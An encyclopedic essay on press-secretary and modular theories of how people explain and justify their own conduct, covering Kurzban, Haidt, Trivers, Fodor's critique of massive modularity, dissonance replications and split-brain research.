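# Press-Secretary and Modular Accounts of Moral Self-Presentation

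## What do press-secretary accounts of the mind claim?

Press-secretary accounts are a family of theories about how people explain their own conduct. Proponents think the mental system that produces these explanations works like a press secretary, who speaks for a government without running it. The system presents the person in a good light, has little control over what the person does, and often lacks the information needed for a correct explanation. The person still believes the explanation. The idea draws on evolutionary biology, social psychology and the philosophy of mind. The psychologist Robert Kurzban ties it to a mind made up of modules, mental mechanisms that each specialise in one function. Jonathan Haidt, also a psychologist, developed a version for moral judgment. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a related theory of the function of reasoning, and the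 writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson look for hidden motives in everyday institutions. Moral conduct is the central case for most of them, because people watch one another's honesty and fairness closely and ask for reasons when someone seems to fall short.

### The basic terms

Suppose a manager promotes a friend to a senior post over an equally experienced colleague. When asked why, she says he was the stronger candidate, and she means it. Suppose also that friendship tipped the decision, meaning that if she had been friends with the colleague instead, with both records unchanged, she would have promoted the colleague and given the same reason.

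Whether her answer is a lie, an honest error, or a confabulation depends on details that an onlooker cannot see. If she knows that friendship decided the matter and cites merit anyway, she is lying. If friendship played no part and she misread the sales figures, she has made an honest error, which might as easily have gone against her friend. Confabulation is a false account, given without intent to deceive, that fills a gap in what the speaker knows. The manager is confabulating if she has no idea what tipped the decision and an answer about merit occurs to her when she is asked. Confabulated answers need not flatter anyone. A man who sat on the left side of the train for no reason he could name may also be confabulating when he tells his wife he chose it for the view.

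Rationalisation means producing reasons for a judgment or act after something else has settled it. The manager chooses her friend because she likes him, then searches the files for grounds. Those grounds may be true and may even justify the promotion, but they are not why she made it. Self-deception requires a motive that keeps a false or unwarranted belief in place. For example, the manager might put the colleague's file away half read when it starts to look better than her friend's, because she wants to keep thinking of herself as fair. Philosophers dispute whether she must also, at some level, know the truth. In this literature, moral hypocrisy means either wanting to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires, or condemning others for what one does oneself. The manager would be a hypocrite in the first sense if she convened an interview panel purely for show,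 and in the second if she complained when the head of sales promoted his golf partner.

More than one of these terms can apply to the same answer. Press-secretary accounts apply most directly to the sincere manager who rationalises or confabulates, filling gaps in her account in ways that favour her.

### Four separate claims

That picture combines four claims about the manager. She lacks access to what caused her choice (hidden causes). The mental system that produced her explanation is distinct from the one that produced the choice (a separate explainer). The explaining system's function is to protect her standing with other people (reputation). She believes what she says (sincerity). Evidence for any one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for all four, so we should consider how each could be true without the others and what would count against it.

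People can be unaware of what causes their thoughts and decisions even when nobody's reputation is at stake. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, a primer on the evolutionary study of the mind, give the example of seeing one's mother walk. Some circuits analyse the object's shape, some detect motion and judge its direction and distance, and others classify the object as human and recognise the face. The viewer is aware only of Mum walking. Researchers can't rerun the manager's promotion decision, but they could test whether such causes are hidden by giving many managers the same pair of files and randomly varying which candidate is the friend. If the managers' estimates of how far friendship swayed them matched the measured effect, and did so better than the guesses of outsiders who had read the same files, that would be evidence that the causes were not hidden from them.

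Separation does not imply ignorance or spin. A company's spokeswoman can attend every meeting and report each one accurately. If the mind has a separate explainer, there should be dissociations between explaining and choosing. For example, an injury or a distraction might change how a person explains their choices without changing the choices, or the reverse. The claim would be hard to defend if everything that disturbed choosing disturbed explaining correspondingly, and if every piece of information that could influence the choice could also appear in the explanation. Separation is probably the hardest of the four claims to establish. A single system with a poor record of its own workings would also give wrong explanations, so errors alone do not show that there are two systems.

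The claim about reputation does not depend on the other three. A job applicant who knowingly improves his CV serves his reputation through what psychologists call impression management, the deliberate kind of favourable self-description. If the explaining system has a reputational function, mistaken explanations should favour the speaker, and should probably do so more when someone whose opinion matters is listening. It would count against the claim if embarrassing errors were as common as flattering ones. It would also count against the claim, though less decisively, if errors were equally flattering without an audience, since a defender can reply that a mechanism that evolved for public use also runs in private. That reply is somewhat plausible, but it makes the claim harder to refute.

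A mistaken explanation can also serve a different end. In *And a Machiavellian Spin Doctor Shall Lead Them from the Spotlight*, a review of Kurzban's 2010 book, Mather and Hurst (2010) discuss an experiment by Dutton and Aron (1974) in which men crossed a frightening bridge. On the usual reading, the men mistook the arousal caused by the bridge for attraction to a woman experimenter. Mather and Hurst suggest that this mistake could bring reproductive benefits. The suggestion is speculative, and even if it is right, it concerns mating rather than what others think of a man's character. The experiment therefore bears only on whether people can be unaware of what causes their feelings.

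Sincerity is the most ordinary of the four. A woman who says that she took an umbrella because it was raining is sincere and usually correct. Sincerity is also a fact about the person, since a mechanism does not believe or disbelieve things in the everyday sense. A theorist can therefore describe the explaining system as manipulative in its function and still call the manager honest. Evidence against the manager's sincerity would be a story that changes when she has something to lose by telling it. For example, she might cite merit in public but be privately willing to bet that an independent panel would pick the colleague, or she might give a different answer once she thinks that a working lie detector is attached to her.

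### From president to press secretary

A government press secretary presents decisions that other people have made and answers hostile questions about them. Colleagues sometimes withhold facts from the press office on purpose, because a spokesman who does not know something can deny it without lying. On 24 October 1983 reporters asked Larry Speakes, Ronald Reagan's chief spokesman, whether the United States was about to invade Grenada. National security staff had told him that the idea was preposterous, and he passed this on. American troops landed the next morning. Speakes had made a false statement in good faith, and it suited the people who had misled him. He also deceived the press knowingly, and admitted in his memoir *Speaking Out* (1988) that he had made up quotations for Reagan at the Geneva summit of 1985. Press secretaries know that their job is to persuade, and some of them lie,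 but the metaphor draws only on cases like Grenada, in which the spokesman believes the false statement he makes and it serves the people he speaks for.

The press-secretary image displaced Cosmides and Tooby's comparison of the brain to the federal government and the conscious self to the President. In their example, the Secretary of Defense tells the President that the Bosnian Serbs are violating a ceasefire. Thousands of officials, soldiers and agents contributed to that report, each leaving out most of the details they knew, so the President receives a conclusion and cannot reconstruct how anyone reached it. The comparison captures hidden causes very well, but a President suggests someone in command. His officials also leave out details because they think them unimportant, whereas a press secretary's colleagues may leave them out because they are embarrassing. Finally, the President in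 the example does not have to justify himself to anyone.

Press-secretary accounts describe the conscious self as a spokesperson that addresses an audience without being in charge of the mind or knowing everything that happens in it. The comparison also suggests a reason for some of this ignorance. As Mather and Hurst describe Kurzban's view, the press-secretary module can get information from other modules or ignore them, which preserves plausible deniability, and it may receive only information that the person would be happy to make public. Kurzban calls the benefit of not knowing "strategic ignorance". He also calls the module a "Machiavellian spin doctor". Machiavelli's princes generally knew what they were doing, which is hard to square with a sincere press secretary, so the phrase makes most sense as a description of the module's function.

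Kurzban denies in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010) that there is a single "I" behind the mind's modules; he describes each person as "a contentious 'we'". The press-secretary metaphor therefore fits his account imperfectly, because a press secretary normally works for a president or other employer, and his account of the mind has no equivalent.

### Who used which image

The idea behind press-secretary accounts is older than the name, and the early arguments of Richard Alexander and Robert Trivers do not depend on an inner spokesman. In the mid-1970s Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, argued that natural selection had probably worked against people's becoming conscious of their own selfish motives. Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, briefly made a similar argument in his foreword to the first edition of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Animals deceive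 one another, so selection favours the ability to detect deceit. This in turn favours some self-deception, because a deceiver who is unaware of the truth cannot show signs of knowing it. In *Deceit and Self-Deception*, a review of Trivers's book on the subject, Forbes (2011) recalls that Trivers kept returning to the theme for more than thirty years. In Edge's *Deceit and Self-Deception*, Trivers adds that self-deception also saves mental effort. Conscious lying is demanding, more so as the lie becomes more detailed and has to be kept up for longer, and a partly unconscious lie leaves more capacity for whatever comes next. In *Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, he grants that the evolutionary case for deceiving oneself is less obvious than the case for deceiving others.

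Humphrey and Dennett (1989) use the idea of a spokesman in *Speaking for Our Selves*, an essay on multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder. They imagine a visitor to Washington who asks for "Mr American Self" and finds only the Treasury, the courts, the Defense Department and other agencies, each working in relative independence. Yet every country has a head of state, perhaps with no executive power, who speaks for it to other countries. Humphrey and Dennett propose that a person likewise needs a "Head of Mind". In fairly literal terms, the brain's language systems must get their instructions from somewhere, and whichever subsystem currently supplies them gains the authority of a spokesman. On this view, selves exist mainly to handle social interactions.

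Humphrey and Dennett's head of state has more power than a press secretary. They give it "a real, if limited, causal role", and it shapes the nation's later conduct by standing for some of its values and playing down unfortunate parts of its history. Their proposal about ordinary selves relies far more on this analogy than on the clinical evidence, which was thin. They found little sign that people outside the consulting room had noticed patients' separate selves, and they took seriously the possibility that therapists were producing the condition.

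Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that a person who has to justify a judgment builds a case for it as a lawyer would. Baumeister and Newman (1994) had earlier written of "intuitive lawyers". Unlike a lawyer, who knows she is arguing for a client, the person in Haidt's account believes that the reasoning produced the judgment, an error he calls the "wag-the-dog illusion". The motives that bias the reasoning are only partly reputational. Haidt lists concern for impressions and smooth relations with others, but also the wish to protect one's self-image and worldview from contradiction, which can operate when nobody is watching.

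In Pacific Standard's *Big Ideas in Social Science*, an interviewer asks Haidt whether thinking of one's moral decisions as rational is a kind of self-deception, and he agrees. That does not follow on the definition given above, because the mistake need not have a motive. People might believe that reasoning led them to a verdict simply because they remember the reasoning and not the workings of the intuition. The lawyer and press-secretary images later became nearly interchangeable, and Kurzban was not the only one to use the second. The philosopher Tamler Sommers published an interview with Haidt under the heading "Reason is the press secretary of the emotions", and Haidt wrote of an in-house press secretary in *The Righteous Mind* (2012).

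Kurzban's account is the most explicit about the mechanisms involved. In 2007 he and Athena Aktipis introduced the "social cognitive interface", a set of mechanisms that store and present favourable, defensible claims about oneself, and his 2010 book made the press secretary central to the account. Simler and Hanson applied the metaphor to medicine, schooling, charity and politics in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). Mercier and Sperber don't use the metaphor. In their argumentative theory, people produce reasons chiefly to persuade others and to justify themselves, so reputation is only one of the purposes that reasons serve.

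| Theory | Main image | Hidden causes | Separate explainer | Serves reputation | Sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander; Trivers (1970s) | None | Yes, selfish motives above all | Not claimed | Yes, by misleading others | Yes |
| Humphrey and Dennett | Head of state | Partly | Yes, whichever subsystem directs speech | Partly | Yes |
| Haidt (2001) | Lawyer | Yes | Two kinds of process, no special module | Partly | Yes |
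| Kurzban | Press secretary | Yes | Yes, a module or set of modules | Yes | Usually |
| Mercier and Sperber | None fixed | Largely | Yes, a mechanism for handling reasons | Partly, alongside persuasion | Usually |
| Simler and Hanson | Press secretary | Partly, since people half know | Loosely | Yes | Mostly |

The columns do not capture one disagreement, which is about whether the truth is somewhere in the mind at all. Trivers tends to assume that it is. In Edge's *A Full-Force Storm with Gale Winds Blowing*, he speaks of hiding things in the unconscious, where other people have more trouble finding them. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) use a split between conscious and unconscious memories or attitudes to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. If that describes the manager, a test subtle enough to get past her own account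 should recover some trace of her colleague's better record. Strategic ignorance does not imply this, because she may never have compared the two files closely enough for there to be anything to recover.

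## How does the modular account work, and does it need a modular mind?

In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), Kurzban and Aktipis try to explain how a person can sincerely describe herself in flattering terms while her brain holds information that contradicts the description. The manager might tell everyone that her friend was the stronger candidate, and mean it, yet keep giving the most difficult client to the colleague she passed over. On their account, one set of mechanisms guides what she says about her friend, another guides how she assigns work, and the two share only some of their information.

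### From specialised mechanisms to a store of favourable claims

The argument begins with a broad definition of a module. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) define modules by functional specialisation. Each module evolved because of some job it did and processes only information of a particular form. Light and sound both reach the eyes, for example, but the eyes process only light. Barrett and Kurzban expect the mind to contain many modules, partly because a person could draw practically endless inferences from any set of facts. A mechanism with a narrow job can have built-in assumptions about that job, so it doesn't have to search through every possible inference.

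Barrett and Kurzban's evidence from reasoning includes an experiment by Gigerenzer and Hug (1992). Participants chose which cards to turn over to check whether anyone had broken a rule that people who have worked for 15 years receive a pension. Those playing a worker tended to look for employers who had withheld a pension, while those playing an employer tended to look for employees drawing pensions they had not earned. Barrett and Kurzban connect such results with a mechanism for detecting cheats. The results may also have a more general explanation, which is that people use ordinary reasoning and look hardest for the violation that would cost them money.

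Specialised mechanisms could still share all their information, so the account also needs encapsulation, which limits that sharing. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer, so her brain represents them as equal and unequal at the same time.

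The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who did most to bring modules into psychology, used this illusion in his 2011 review of Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books. A reader, Charles Lindholm, replied that W.H.R. Rivers had found Melanesians less susceptible to it than Europeans during the Torres Straits expedition of 1898. Encapsulation is compatible with that finding, because growing up among square-cornered buildings may affect how a person's visual system develops even if nothing she later learns about the two lines can change how they look to her.

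Barrett and Kurzban also give an example that is closer to social life than vision is. Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) offered people fudge shaped like faeces, and many were reluctant to eat it even though they knew it was fudge. Critics pointed out that people would eat it for a small payment. Barrett and Kurzban reply that people don't normally ask to be paid to eat fudge, so the disgust must have persisted despite what they knew. They seem right, but the example shows only that one emotional response is unaffected by one kind of information.

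Kurzban and Aktipis apply the same idea to people's representations of themselves. If the mechanisms that guide someone's conduct are partly encapsulated from those that supply her explanations, her brain can hold two incompatible versions of the same event. She need not notice the conflict, because she may never consider the two versions together.

We still need to explain why the version the manager gives to others is the flattering one. Fodor held that the function of human cognition is to arrive at true beliefs. Barrett and Kurzban disagree, arguing that natural selection preserves mechanisms for their effects on survival and reproduction. True beliefs usually help, since a man who thinks a deep river is shallow may drown. But part of the value of beliefs about one's own character depends on how other people respond to them. If the manager's staff think she is fair, they will work with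 her willingly whether or not they are right.

The function of the social cognitive interface is to influence what others think of a person's traits, abilities and prospects. Kurzban and Aktipis propose that it stores claims that are favourable but still negotiable, meaning that others cannot easily settle them. The manager cannot credibly claim that her friend doubled sales if the accounts show otherwise, but she can claim that he has better judgment. These claims have to be consistent enough with what the audience knows, or can find out, for the audience to accept them, but the interface did not evolve to keep them consistent with everything else in the mind.

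### How much exaggeration pays

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between favourability and plausibility. Suppose a speaker can overstate her merits by an amount *x* between 0 and 1. She gains *x* if her listeners believe her and nothing if they don't, and the probability that they believe her is 1 − *x*. Her expected gain is therefore *x*(1 − *x*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *x* is 0.5. It is only 0.16 when *x* is 0.2, because she gains little even if believed, and also 0.16 when *x* is 0.8, because she is rarely believed.

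Friends know more about her, so let the probability that they believe her be 1 − 2*x*. Her expected gain is then *x*(1 − 2*x*), which is highest when she exaggerates by 0.25. Exaggerating by 0.5, which worked best on strangers, would gain her nothing because no friend would believe her.

Dianne Tice and colleagues found differences in the same direction across the five studies in *When Modesty Prevails* (1995). In the first two, people described themselves more modestly to friends than to strangers. People also remembered an interaction less well if they had been modest with a stranger or had promoted themselves to a friend. Tice and colleagues interpret the poorer memory as a sign that both strategies went against well-practised habits.

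The result fits the model, but there are other possible explanations. Friends may already know about a person's successes, which makes mentioning them pointless, and boasting may be bad manners among people who are close. A better test would leave out friendship and vary what the audience can check. Barry Schlenker came close to this in 1975. Students who expected to do badly on a test still described themselves favourably to a group if their results would stay secret, but were more modest if the group would see them. This is good evidence that people adjust their claims to what others can find out, but it doesn't show that they believe those claims, since a calculating liar would make the same adjustment.

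The model also assumes that a speaker loses nothing when her exaggeration is disbelieved, which is unrealistic. According to *On the Advantages of Modesty* (1995), people liked self-enhancers less than people who described themselves in a balanced way, mainly because the self-enhancers seemed less honest. If the speaker loses 0.2 whenever her listeners disbelieve her, her best exaggeration falls from 0.5 to 0.4 with strangers and from 0.25 to 0.15 with friends. Even then, understatement is never her best choice in the model, so something other than this trade-off must be responsible when people sincerely rate themselves below their real merits.

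Trivers's argument about leakage adds a risk that only speakers who know they are exaggerating run. They may look nervous, sound over-controlled or lose track of the story. Suppose these signs increase with the size of the exaggeration, so that strangers believe a knowing exaggerator with probability 1 − 1.5*x*. Her best exaggeration is then about 0.33 and her expected gain about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a speaker who believes what she says. The evidence for leakage is contested. People in laboratory studies do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, but von Hippel and Trivers reply that such studies leave out the familiarity and high stakes of real life.

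Kurzban's idea of strategic ignorance does not depend on Trivers being right about leakage. People generally blame someone less for a harm she did not know about, so ignorance can protect her reputation even when nobody around her is good at spotting lies.

### Dissonance as a problem of public consistency

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour, and that they reduce it by changing one of the conflicting elements. In the usual experiment, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter stresses to some students that they are free to refuse and simply tells the others to write. The theory predicts that students with more choice should feel more dissonance and so change their attitude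 more (Sleegers et al., 2024, *When Replication Fails*).

Kurzban and Aktipis suggest that the trouble comes from appearing inconsistent. Their account can't treat inconsistency as disturbing in itself, because if a brain routinely holds contradictory representations, most contradictions must cause no discomfort. Nobody is upset by the Müller-Lyer lines, for example. A student who freely argued for higher fees has to explain why, and her essay is easier to defend if she now thinks that higher fees might not be so bad. On this reading, choice matters because it removes the excuse that a student following instructions would have.

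The evidence about choice has since become much weaker. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, published in 2024 by Vaidis and colleagues, repeated the experiment across many laboratories. They found no significant difference in attitude between students who wrote the essay under high choice and those who wrote it under low choice. They did find a difference between students who argued against their own view and those who wrote on a neutral subject. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers, a member of the team, says this second result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

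The failure to find an effect of choice counts against Kurzban and Aktipis's account as well as Festinger's. The remaining result gives little support to either, because writing a page of arguments for higher fees might persuade the writer without any discomfort or concern for what people think of her. A defender of Kurzban and Aktipis could still say that a student writing for a researcher she will never meet again has hardly any reputation at stake. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, turns to military conscription, fraternity hazing and religious prophecy. These settings suit the reputational reading better, because a new fraternity member has to keep living with the people who watched him being humiliated.

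Another test uses the bogus pipeline, a sham lie detector that participants believe can reveal their real attitudes. The machine should make students in dissonance experiments go back to their old attitude if they are lying about the new one, and should make no difference if they have changed their minds completely. Kurzban and Aktipis's account suggests that the change will shrink, because a favourable claim is less defensible when the audience seems able to check it. But a student who sincerely believes her new attitude has no reason to fear the machine, so the prediction also requires the assumption that the prospect of being checked affects what the interface stores, not only what she is willing to say.

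Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi (1978) found that attitude change appeared on an ordinary questionnaire but not with the bogus pipeline machine. That looks like impression management, which would weaken the claim of sincerity. But Stults, Messé and Kerr (1984) found that the change returned once participants had time to get used to the machine. They suggested that people who are new to it blame it for their discomfort and so have no need to change their attitude. These results alone do not decide between the theories.

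### Fodor's objections

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor applied the idea of a module mainly to perception and language. He thought the systems behind thought and problem-solving were not modular, because anything a person knows might be relevant to a question she is considering. Massive modularity is the later thesis that most or all of the mind, including reasoning and judgment, consists of modules. In his review of Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books, Fodor takes him to hold that a mind is a bundle of encapsulated mechanisms with nobody in charge. Fodor also rejected Kurzban's evolutionary premises, and had co-written a book against the standard theory of natural selection. But his main objections to massive modularity do not depend on his views about evolution.

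One of them concerns how beliefs combine. Suppose the manager believes that her friend has applied for the job and that the interviews are on Tuesday. She will normally put the two beliefs together, and may ask someone else to chair the panel that day. Kurzban explains how a person can hold contradictory beliefs by assigning each to a different module. Fodor replies that the same explanation would keep apart harmless beliefs that people combine all the time. If one module holds P and another holds Q, something has to combine them into "P and Q", and he complains that Kurzban doesn't address this.

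Fodor also argues that the number of modules would grow out of control. Kurzban takes it as evidence for modularity that preferences depend on context. People may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while they are drinking tea. A single list of preferences would need an entry for each combination, and Kurzban thinks this favors modules that can switch on and off separately. Fodor answers that every entry saved would require another module, so there would have to be one for coffee, one for wine and one for coffee in the morning.

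Fodor's broadest objection is that people need an "executive", a system that draws inferences from all their beliefs and directs their behaviour. He argues that people often succeed in what they do because their behaviour is coherent, and that it is coherent because an executive makes rational inferences. The reviewer for Times Higher Education also describes Kurzban's model as one without oversight, in which the cues an organism meets determine which module prevails, and suggests that this is why fast-food outlets stay open after the pubs close. Such a model explains buying a kebab at midnight reasonably well, but it doesn't explain well how the same person organises a wedding over eighteen months.

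### What the two sides mean by "module"

Evolutionary psychologists reply that Fodor is attacking a view they don't hold. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, trace the dispute to a confusion between levels of analysis. For example, a patient describes a searing pain, and her doctor describes a pinched nerve whose function is to relay pain signals. Both descriptions are correct, but nobody would look for the feeling of pain as an extra part next to the nerve. Pietraszewski and Wertz think Fodor describes the mind at the level of a person who thinks, wants and decides, and treats the processes outside that person's control as modules. Evolutionary psychologists describe functions, and at this level the person is herself the product of many mechanisms. No mechanism could have access to everything the organism knows, because that knowledge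 is spread across all of them.

Barrett and Kurzban's earlier paper supports a more detailed answer. They hold that every mechanism is open to some kinds of information and closed to others, so none is simply encapsulated or unencapsulated. They expect mechanisms for judgment and decision to combine information from many sources. They count even a general rule of logic as specialised, because the rule that takes someone from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works only on statements of that form. By the same reasoning, a mechanism that joined any two beliefs into one would be a module with a very wide range of inputs.

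They also deny that the mind needs a central system to send each piece of information to the right module. Different enzymes can work in the same solution, each binding only the molecules that fit it, with nothing sorting the molecules beforehand. Mechanisms in the mind might take their inputs from a common pool in the same way. Nor would the mind need a separate module for wanting coffee in the morning. One mechanism for choosing drinks could take the time of day as an input, just as a single calculator can add any two numbers without a separate part for each sum. Fodor's bookkeeping objection works only if every preference needs its own module, and defining a module as a functional specialisation doesn't require that.

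It is less clear whether this removes the need for an executive. The enzyme comparison explains how information reaches the right mechanism, but not what happens when two mechanisms prompt incompatible actions. Competition between them might settle many such cases, and long-term planning might come from mechanisms that compare goals and suppress distractions. If so, those mechanisms would do much of what Fodor assigned to the executive. The disagreement would then be about how widely information travels and how much control a few systems have over the rest, both of which can be tested by experiment.

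The dispute is not only a misunderstanding. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor acknowledged that "module" could mean any functionally distinct part of the mind, such as a box in a flow chart, but said he meant something more contentious. Pietraszewski and Wertz conclude that massive modularity in the functional sense is "boringly axiomatic" for anyone who accepts evolution and materialism, and they recommend giving up the unqualified word "modularity". If they are right, massive modularity in this sense cannot support Kurzban and Aktipis's more surprising conclusions. A mind can have many specialised parts even if the part that explains a person's conduct has all the information that guides it.

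The reply to the P-and-Q objection creates another problem. If the manager's beliefs all enter a common pool, a mechanism that can join "my friend has applied" to "the interviews are on Tuesday" could also join "my friend was the stronger candidate" to "my colleague had the better record". She would then easily notice the contradiction that encapsulation was supposed to keep from her. To avoid this, Kurzban and Aktipis need information about interviews to circulate freely while unflattering information about motives does not. That is possible, but it is a hypothesis about a specific mechanism, and the general case for modules does not establish it.

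The modular account can be tested the way Barrett and Kurzban recommend, by stating which inputs a mechanism accepts and then checking whether those inputs affect its output. If the account is right about the social cognitive interface, what people sincerely say about themselves should depend on what the listener knows and how important the listener is. Unflattering information that demonstrably affects people's choices should often have no effect on how they explain those choices, even when they have every reason to be accurate.

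### What survives if massive modularity is false

Most of the account does not need massive modularity. The trade-off between favourability and plausibility applies to anyone who benefits from a good reputation and talks to people who can check her claims, however her mind is organised. Selection could also have favoured useful beliefs over true ones in a mind with a single general reasoning system. Such a system might search harder for welcome evidence than for unwelcome evidence. People can also be unaware of what causes their choices without having modular minds. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977, without relying on any theory of modules, that people often don't know why they chose as they did.

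Holding contradictory representations requires some barrier between them, but ordinary limits on what people bring to mind at one time can provide it. The philosopher David Lewis recalled in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had used these beliefs on different occasions and had not put them together. Explaining this does not require separate modules for the street and the railway. Motives could also work through these limits, for example if the manager tends not to think about her colleague's record when she is thinking about her own fairness. Kurzban's explanation of hypocrisy assigns condemning others and acting oneself to different modules, but it could also work with barriers of this kind.

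Kurzban's claim that there is no "I" over and above the modules would not survive if the mind has a central system that draws on most of what a person knows and directs most of what she does. That system would be a reasonable candidate for the self, and the press secretary would speak for it. Kurzban would also lose his main reason for rejecting the term "self-deception", which is that a modular mind contains no single self to deceive.

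The social cognitive interface itself is less certain. It could exist in a mind that was otherwise not modular, just as Fodor accepted modules for vision alongside a general system for thought. But nearly all the behaviour that Kurzban and Aktipis explain with it, from modesty among friends to changes of attitude in dissonance experiments, could also come from a general reasoner who wants to look good and is not very good at observing herself. To show that there is a separate explainer, they would need cases in which the system that explains an action is not the one that produced it, such as those of the split-brain patients in whom Michael Gazzaniga thought he had found an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere.

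## What do split-brain, paralysed and amnesic patients show about self-explanation?

In January 1976 surgeons cut the corpus callosum of a boy known as P.S., whose epileptic seizures could no longer be controlled. The corpus callosum is the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Cutting it can stop a seizure from spreading to the other half, but it also stops most information from crossing. Tests on P.S. soon produced the example that is still the best known of a person explaining an action without access to its cause.

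### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Each hemisphere of the brain receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, had P.S. sit about a metre from a screen and look at a dot in the middle. They flashed a word to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for him to move his eyes. A word to the left of the dot therefore reached only his right hemisphere, and he could not say what it was.

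Patients who can't name something may still recognise it. In Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025), the psychologist Michael Miller gives the example of a patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed. The patient can't tell the experimenter what it is, but if she asks him to use it, he runs it through his hair.

In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Gazzaniga and LeDoux described a trial in which they showed P.S. a chicken claw on the right of the screen and a snow scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said that was simple, and explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The 2014 paper *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* uses the trial to illustrate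 the left hemisphere's tendency to produce explanations under uncertainty.

P.S. could see both cards he had pointed to, so a stranger who saw the claw, the chicken and the shovel but not the snow might have guessed roughly the same answer. But P.S. gave it as the reason for his choice, not as a guess. Gazzaniga inferred that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that makes sense of whatever the person does, including actions that began elsewhere in the brain. He thought healthy people have one too.

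The trial clearly shows that a person can be unaware of what caused his choice and still give a reason for it. It is weaker evidence that separate systems explain and choose. P.S.'s left hemisphere produced the explanation, but it had also chosen the chicken, and his explanation of that choice was correct. The surgery had separated the information on the two sides of his brain, which is different from separating explaining from choosing. The answer about the shed also doesn't make P.S. look good, beyond making him look less confused than if he had said he had no idea.

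P.S. was also unusual in that he could understand written and spoken language with his right hemisphere and answer questions put to it by arranging Scrabble letters. When LeDoux and colleagues asked his right hemisphere what job he would pick, he spelled out "automobile race", but when they asked him aloud he said he would be a draftsman. They had seen no other split-brain patient with so much language in the right hemisphere, and warned that his case showed what is possible but might not reflect what is normal.

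### How divided are split-brain patients?

Gazzaniga's inference assumes that the snow scene could not reach the hemisphere that produced P.S.'s speech. Later studies have complicated that assumption. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides of the dispute, reports that every patient tested so far can indicate, aloud or with either hand, that something appeared on the left and where it was. When patients in the early studies said they saw nothing, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

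In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues described a split-brain patient whose performance depended on where a picture appeared but not on how he responded. He matched pictures better when they appeared on the left, even when he answered aloud or with his right hand, and labelled them better when they appeared on the right. The classic account predicts that the left hand should do best with pictures on the left and speech with pictures on the right. Pinto's group argued that perception is divided in these patients while control of action stays largely unified.

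De Haan and colleagues give several possible reasons for this unity. Surgeons leave the connections beneath the cortex intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. A patient may also cue himself, for example with a tiny eye movement that passes information from one hemisphere to the other. The review concludes that the evidence can't settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of a patient called DDC, suggests the answer may depend on the task, because his automatic processing of shapes seemed divided and his deliberate processing seemed unified.

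Whether the chicken-claw trial is a case of self-explanation depends on this dispute. If P.S. was one person with badly integrated information, he misexplained his own choice. If he was two people, one of them misexplained what the other had done.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, defend the classic picture. They tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum and one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre at the back. In one task the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to point to the same spot on that hand or the corresponding spot on the other hand. TJ, one of the three with a complete cut, was right on all 26 trials within a hand but on only 4 of 30 between hands. BT made no mistakes in either case.

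TJ also gave an explanation when she couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple pattern with her right hand. After some effort, she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then completed most of the patterns easily with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have produced this explanation, and it looks more like an excuse than P.S.'s remark about the shed does. But bad eyesight is a reasonable guess for anyone who suddenly can't copy a pattern, and TJ attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

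Each test had few trials. One patient, NR, named three of five objects he felt with his left hand, which counted as a failure because the score was just short of being significantly above chance. The patients also had different amounts of time to recover. BT first took the tests almost six years after his operation, while NR took them only six months after his. The study is good evidence that a complete cut can leave severe divisions, at least in touch, but it doesn't show that every patient is as divided as TJ.

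In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues report brain scans from the same group of patients. Activity in the two hemispheres remained widely synchronised in patients who had some connecting fibres left, even with only a centimetre intact. If so few fibres can keep a brain integrated, a lack of connections between the hemispheres is unlikely to be what keeps a healthy person from knowing why she acted. The manager who promoted her friend has all of these connections, so defenders of a press-secretary account have to identify some other barrier in her mind.

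### Denying one's own paralysis

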